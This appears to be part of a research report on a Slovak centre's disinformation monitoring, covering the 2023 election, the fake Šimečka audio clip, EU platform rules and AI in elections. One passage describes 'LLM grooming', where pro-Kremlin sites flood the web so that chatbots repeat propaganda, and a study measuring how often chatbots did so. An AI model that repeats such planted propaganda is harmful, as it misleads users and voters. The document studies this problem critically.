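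Reset, a non-profit organisation in London, studied the 2023 campaign on a much larger scale than the Centre, which analysed 40 posts a week. In the first half of September, Reset counted over 365,000 posts on Slovak social media that spread disinformation about the election, according to Euronews' *Pro-Russia disinformation floods Slovakia ahead of crucial parliamentary election* (2023). The two results are compatible because Reset measured the volume of disinformation, while the Centre studied the most popular posts from selected pages, whether true or false.

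Reset also found that disinformation that broke the networks' own rules got more than five times the exposure of an average message, and that pro-Kremlin accounts posted over 15% of it. Reset's figure is based on who posted, while the Centre's 15% for pro-Russian themes is based on content, so Reset's figure does not confirm the Centre's. Euronews does not explain how Reset identified disinformation, which makes the total hard to assess.

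### Why Smer won

Smer won the election with 22.9% of the vote. The liberal party Progressive Slovakia came second with 18%, and Hlas, which had split from Smer, came third with 14.7%. Smer, Hlas and SNS then formed a government.

Popularity on Facebook was a poor guide to the results of parties other than Smer. Republika had 28% of the top posts by political actors but won less than the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. Progressive Slovakia had too few top posts to be named in the final report's chart. Smer led both on Facebook and in the election, but popular parties attract more interactions anyway, so its posts may have reflected its support as much as they created it.

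Political scientists mostly look to domestic politics for an explanation. *Return of Illiberalism* (Havlík, Lysek and colleagues, 2024) describes the chaotic government that took office in 2020, its poor handling of the pandemic and its collapse. Turnout tended to shift towards places with more unemployed people and fewer graduates, which suggests that Smer's potential voters were easier to mobilise than liberal ones. The researchers are cautious about this because municipal data cannot show how individuals behaved.

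Leadership mattered too. In an exit poll that Havlík and colleagues analysed, 21% of Smer's voters gave its leader as their main reason, compared with 4% of Progressive Slovakia's. Using a survey from the days after the election, Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025) found in *A Narrow Path to Victory* that voters had responded to Smer's message of strong leadership and its policy offers to particular groups. They said Fico's return also depended on the electoral system, which helped one of Smer's partners into parliament. Tucker (2023), in *The 2023 Slovak elections will likely impact … Slovakia*, also argued that voters had generally focused on domestic politics rather than Ukraine.

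These explanations do not rule out an effect from disinformation. Smer used Facebook, among other places, to present Fico as the leader who would restore order, and false claims about its opponents could have made that message more convincing. However, the Centre's data cannot separate the effect of the false claims from that of the rest of the campaign. The data also end two weeks before the vote, so they do not include the deepfake audio that circulated just before it. In the exit poll, 28% of voters said they had decided in the final week or on election day.

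### Other elections and the loss of CrowdTangle

The Centre's forerunner monitored Slovakia's 2019 presidential election. GLOBSEC found that two of the most common narratives on disinformation channels were about liberalism as a threat and election interference. Both appeared again in the parliamentary campaign a year later.

GLOBSEC's *Slovak parliamentary election 2020* (2020) covered 904 websites, Facebook pages and open Facebook groups over five months. The most popular election content on problematic Facebook pages received 539,323 interactions, 73% more than the most popular content on mainstream media pages. But the researchers had listed 626 problematic pages and only 92 mainstream ones, so the problematic pages had many more chances of a viral post. Among websites, mainstream media had about three times as many interactions as problematic sites.

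The 2020 study came closer to documenting coordination. One article defending Marian Kotleba, the leader of the far-right party ĽSNS, appeared on 46 pages and groups in two months and reached over 146,000 people. The outlet that published it posed as a neutral news site, but investigative journalists had revealed its ties to the party. Even so, the researchers found it hard to tell whether the most active users in open groups were real supporters or trolls. At GLOBSEC's *Slovak Parliamentary Elections 2020*, a discussion of the results, study co-author Sawiris said that domestic actors had shaped the manipulative debate and that anonymity on social media made it impossible to prove a foreign connection.

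The Centre and MEMO 98, another monitoring organisation, jointly judged that voters in Slovakia's 2020 election had enough information to make an informed decision despite the disinformation (MEMO 98, *Slovenské voľby 2020 v informačnom priestore*, 2020).

The 2024 European election also showed that success online does not always bring votes. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *EP election results in Slovakia* cites an analysis by the news site Euractiv.sk, which found that the lead candidate for Hlas had the most successful disinformation posts of the campaign. Hlas won 7.18% of the vote, less than half its share the year before, though it might have done even worse without the posts.

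In *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, GLOBSEC's report for 2023 under the EU disinformation code, the Centre wrote that its choice of countries for future research on political advertising would depend on available projects and funding.

This research also depends on Meta, which shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. Researchers have to apply for access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. The Centre could still use Gerulata's software or other commercial tools. If a new study found fewer interactions with problematic sources than in 2023, the researchers would have to rule out the change of tool as the cause, and they can no longer run the old and new tools side by side to check.

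## Online platforms and AI-generated disinformation

Platforms decide which posts people see and which false posts carry a warning, so the Centre also tries to influence the EU rules that platforms must follow. Those rules were new when Slovakia voted in September 2023, and the election became an early test of how platforms handle AI-generated disinformation.

### The EU rules and the Centre's part in them

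The strictest duties in the DSA apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the risks its service creates, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. This can extend to posts that are legal but harmful. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The first 19 services came under these rules at the end of August 2023, a month before the Slovak vote.

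The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (April 2024) explain how companies could meet this duty during elections. They recommend moderators who know the local language, a dedicated team for each election, links to official voting information, and a tested emergency plan. Depending on the risk, these measures should start one to six months before the election period and last at least a month after the vote. Companies may choose other measures, but they still have to reduce the risk.

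The EU's disinformation code began as a voluntary agreement between platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and NGOs, each of which chose the commitments that suited its work. In July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the DSA. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check whether the very large platforms that have signed keep their commitments.

GLOBSEC's entry as a signatory, GLOBSEC (2023), says that the Centre carries out the organisation's commitments. These mostly concern research and media literacy, since the Centre has no platform to moderate. In 2023 it sat on four subgroups of the code's task force: crisis response, monitoring and reporting, generative AI, and elections. This gives the Centre direct contact with officials and platform staff, but the task force, which the Commission chairs, decides by consensus, so the Centre cannot impose anything on a company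 that disagrees. In its report for that year, GLOBSEC did not fill in the field for how many people its research had reached.

On 7 December 2023, Klingová and her colleague Jana Kazaz told the code's signatories how platforms had dealt with AI-generated disinformation during the Slovak election. The best-known example of this disinformation was a fake audio recording.

### The fake recording of Šimečka and Tódová

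Two days before the election, a clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist at Denník N. The conversation never happened. The clip consisted of still pictures, subtitles and poor-quality audio that imitated their voices. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Tódová said the clip had seemed too ridiculous for anyone to believe.

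Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the clip spread on 28 September:

- After 10:00: someone created the video file, according to its metadata.
- 11:43: a Russian state news agency reported a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence service that the United States was manipulating the election in favour of Progressive Slovakia.
- 12:05: Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded the clip to his Telegram followers from a private account called "Gabika Ha".
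- About 15:00: Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on his two Facebook accounts.
- About 16:00: the police warned the public about AI-generated videos and recordings.
- Shortly before 22:00: the news agency AFP published a fact-check, and Facebook labelled the clip as false the same day.

Nobody has established who made the recording. Its message matched the Russian statement, and Harabin repeated the claim of American manipulation on Russian state television. Daniel Milo, who had worked on the 2017 Index at GLOBSEC, by then headed the interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats. He saw similarities between the clip and the Russian statement but said nobody could yet prove a connection. Tódová filed a criminal complaint, according to IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*.

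The timing made the clip hard to rebut. Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the election for the 48 hours before the polls open. Šimečka and Denník N denied the conversation at once, and the police and AFP also responded, but the silence made it harder for a denial to reach as many people as it would have during the campaign. Checking the clip also took time. AFP's fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no affordable and reliable tool for detecting AI-generated audio and had to consult experts. AFP's article appeared about seven hours after Marček's posts.

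Meta's policy on manipulated media prohibited videos edited to make people say things they had never said, but it did not cover faked audio, as Schneier pointed out in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. Telegram, where the clip first surfaced, was not on the Commission's list of very large platforms. The Slovak media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which blocked or deleted content, but the clip was still on Telegram in November.

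The Centre itself counted how Meta treated 48 posts with AI-generated videos that questioned the integrity of the election. Meta removed 15, labelled 14 and left 19 up without a fact-checker's label, according to GLOBSEC's *Guidelines for Social Media Platforms and Search Engines to Safeguard Elections*. The counts show that Meta treated posts of the same kind inconsistently, but the proportions may not hold for all such content because GLOBSEC does not explain how it found the posts.

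The Centre's regular monitoring tracked public pages, so it would probably have missed most of the clip's spread even if it had continued until election day. People shared the recording mainly through personal accounts, which CrowdTangle did not cover. Kőváry Sólymos found only about 20 posts about the clip on the pages, public groups and verified profiles that the tool could search.

### Did the recording swing the election?

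After Smer's victory, some foreign newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung, partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But exit polls are taken after people vote, so any effect of the recording would have appeared in them as well as in the official count. The difference between the polls and the count therefore suggests a polling error. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

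The size of the audience also counts against the claim. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. Barca concluded that over 100,000 people had seen the recording on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. If these were 130,000 different voters, more than half of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for the lead. The clip also circulated on Telegram and in chain emails, so the true audience was larger, but many who heard it would never have voted for Šimečka.

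A much smaller effect could still have mattered, because SNS, which Smer needed for its majority, cleared the 5% threshold by only about 18,000 votes. There is no evidence that the recording brought SNS those votes, but comparing the two largest parties cannot rule it out.

De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea of an election swung by deepfakes "reductive". They point instead to years of pro-Kremlin messaging, historical sympathy for Russia, the chaotic previous government and low trust in institutions. Their article is a commentary with no new data on voters, and much of its evidence comes from GLOBSEC surveys, in which only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government and over half believed disinformation about election manipulation. These figures could support the conclusion that a recording made little difference because many people already expected fraud, or that it made more difference because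 those people were more likely to believe it.

Afifi's paper *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters. The paper draws on existing literature and describes its analysis as speculative and hypothetical because of a lack of data. Its conclusion still needs to be tested, for example by comparing turnout among similar people who had and had not heard the clip.

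Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, did not blame the recording, although his party had more reason than anyone to do so. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he said the party's own analysis suggested that it had done better than Smer among voters who decided in the last days. The party may have wanted to believe that its campaign ended well, but the available evidence makes it unlikely that the recording put Smer in first place.

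### What the Centre asked for and what the Commission adopted

The Commission consulted the public on its draft election guidelines in February and March 2024. The Centre's comments drew heavily on the Slovak election. A political party had paid to promote a deepfake video of President Zuzana Čaputová, and the advertisement ran even during the pre-election silence. Meta had run a media literacy campaign with cartoons in English, which many older Slovaks do not speak.

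| The Centre's request | The Commission's final recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ban political advertising that contains deepfake disinformation | Label AI-generated content in advertisements and prevent misuse of advertising systems, without a general ban |
| Ban paid content during pre-election silence | Take silence periods into account, without a ban |
| Give researchers faster access to data before the 2024 European election | Provide free access, including to some data that users cannot see, without a deadline |
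| Moderate AI-generated content consistently | Label deepfakes, keep the labels when users share them, and publish how the company enforces its policies |
| Adapt media literacy campaigns to each country and pay local organisations for their work | Work with local organisations and support them financially |
| Review media literacy campaigns within three months of the vote | Review all election measures and publish a version of the review, without a deadline |

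The final text was close to what the Centre had asked for on labels and local knowledge, but included none of the bans or deadlines it wanted. One reason is that the Commission can use guidelines to recommend ways of meeting a legal duty, but not to create new prohibitions. The overlap does not prove that the Centre influenced the text, because the draft already covered AI and local context, for which GLOBSEC praised it, and other organisations also commented.

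The request about advertising has since become less important because Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025, when a new law on the transparency of such ads took effect. But a party can still publish a deepfake as an ordinary post. The Centre had also asked platforms to apply the same rules to politicians' posts as to everyone else's.

### The European Democracy Shield

The Centre had another chance to influence policy in 2025, when the Commission asked for ideas for the European Democracy Shield, its plan to protect elections and public debate from interference. GLOBSEC responded with a submission by Kazaz, Vladislava Gubalova and Hajdu. They proposed:

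- common standards of resilience for all member states, with annual checks on progress;
- working groups of platforms, officials and independent experts that would start monitoring six months before each national election;
- DSA guidelines for smaller platforms where there is substantial evidence of foreign malign influence;
- access to platform data for approved organisations for at least two years at a time;
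- longer-term funding for NGOs, with fewer demands that they find part of the money themselves.

The proposal on smaller platforms addresses the gap that Telegram exposed in 2023. Some of the other proposals would also benefit GLOBSEC. The submission proposes using the Index as a basis for assessing every member state, and holding a public EU tender for monitoring websites that republish Russian state media. The Commission could still adopt these ideas, but it would have to choose the measures and the contractors independently. The submission has no proposals on generative AI, even though the Centre had been warning about it for more than a year.

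The Commission presented the Shield in November 2025. The European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience* describes one of its main parts, a new EU body for sharing information and coordinating responses. All 27 member states take part, and candidate countries can join, as GLOBSEC had wanted. The body aims to improve early warning and rapid response, but its stated objectives do not include binding standards or annual scores for each country. The closest it had come to either by November 2026 was a workshop on common concepts, methods and standards.

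Researchers, NGOs, fact-checkers and media organisations can apply until 17 January 2027 to join a forum that advises the new body. Platforms are not invited, unlike in the working groups that GLOBSEC proposed.

### What the Centre has found and said about AI

The Centre's early statements on AI were fairly cautious. At an online discussion it held on 20 February 2024, Sophie Murphy Byrne of the technology company Logically said that AI could make disinformation campaigns cheaper and easier to expand, but that traditional campaigns should remain a concern. GLOBSEC's *Event Recap* likewise advises against concentrating only on AI, because networks of fake accounts still spread a great deal of disinformation before elections. It recommends training journalists, preparing rebuttals before a campaign and investigating who makes deepfakes. These are experts' opinions, and the event produced no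 new data.

GLOBSEC's largest study in this area examined the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically copy, translate and publish pro-Kremlin material for readers in many countries. According to *Global Offensive*, CEDMO's summary of the study, Jakub Kubś analysed over 4.3 million of the network's articles and more than 8,000 of its sources. Up to 75% of the material came from Telegram. The sources that supplied the most content did not necessarily have the largest audiences, so organisations that monitor only popular channels may miss them.

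The summary also describes the network's main aim as influencing AI models, but attributes this to earlier studies. Hajdu's opinion piece *Russia's Information War on Your Feed and Your AI* gives the same warning about "LLM grooming", flooding the web with propaganda so that the large language models behind chatbots repeat it. Hajdu acknowledges that very few people read the sites directly, and calls for closer intelligence-sharing and coordinated action against the networks. Kubś's data cover how much the network publishes and where it gets its material, but cannot show how chatbots use it.

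In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots repeat Kremlin-linked disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on such claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers (8%), but used the citation to support a false claim in only four of them.

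All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about narrow claims that reputable media had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which a chatbot finds few reliable sources. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported a month earlier that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for including in that figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

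Their study suggests that the strongest warnings about grooming are exaggerated, but it leaves the question open for Central Europe because all the questions were in English, and a chatbot may find fewer reliable sources in Slovak or Hungarian. The two explanations can also both be true, because a network that invents an obscure story may be the only source on it. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the percentages may no longer apply.

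The network is still active. In February 2026 more than twenty of its websites spread an unfounded story that Ukraine's president had described the front line as "catastrophic" in a call with the Belgian prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The EU had already sanctioned both the company behind the network and its founder.

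### AI in elections since 2025

Newer figures show that AI has become a common tool for spreading disinformation. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and 27% of the incidents it analysed involved AI-generated text, audio or video, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows*. It recorded 505 cases in 2024. The small rise may reflect better detection, and the 27% figure doesn't measure whether AI helped the manipulators.

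Fact-checkers have noticed the same development. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026), which draws on the work of 38 organisations, describes AI-generated content that portrays the EU as a collapsing autocracy. Domestic politicians also use AI. In the Netherlands, political attacks included roughly 400 AI-generated images, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI disinformation stress test*. The article reports mixed evidence on whether deepfakes manipulate people better than other messages, but growing evidence that they damage voters' opinions of the candidates they target.

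The Slovak recording is a limited guide to later elections because it was a single crude clip, and a campaign can now produce convincing voices and images cheaply and in large numbers.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the DSA fear that it will lead platforms to suppress lawful opinions. The phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, and a company that faces a large fine may find it safer to hide too much than too little. The Commission's guidelines are formally optional, but the Commission also enforces the DSA. De Nadal and Jančárik, who want stronger action against misinformation, also warn that laws against it have weakened protections for independent journalism in several countries, including Germany and Hungary.

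The US government has turned this objection into diplomatic pressure. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance accused European governments of censorship in a speech in Munich. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four led organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation, which is similar to the Centre's work.

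Defenders of the DSA reply that most of the recommended measures add information instead of removing posts. The European Commission tells platforms to protect political expression, parody and satire, and to assess the effect on fundamental rights before deciding which deceptive AI content to remove. It also wants them to show that their moderation does not favour particular candidates. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers, none of which required X to delete an opinion.

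This reply is convincing for labels and data access, but weaker for measures that make posts less visible. The Commission suggests that platforms consider reducing the prominence of disinformation, including deceptive content from accounts that have repeatedly spread it. If a platform applied this to whole accounts, using a list like the Centre's list of problematic sources, it would also make satire and ordinary opinions less visible. A platform can limit the damage by judging individual posts, telling users why it acted and letting them appeal.

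In its comments on the draft guidelines, GLOBSEC asked the EU to ensure that the national authorities responsible for the DSA act apolitically. In doing so, it conceded part of the critics' case, since a government that controlled its regulator could use rules against disinformation to pressure its opponents.
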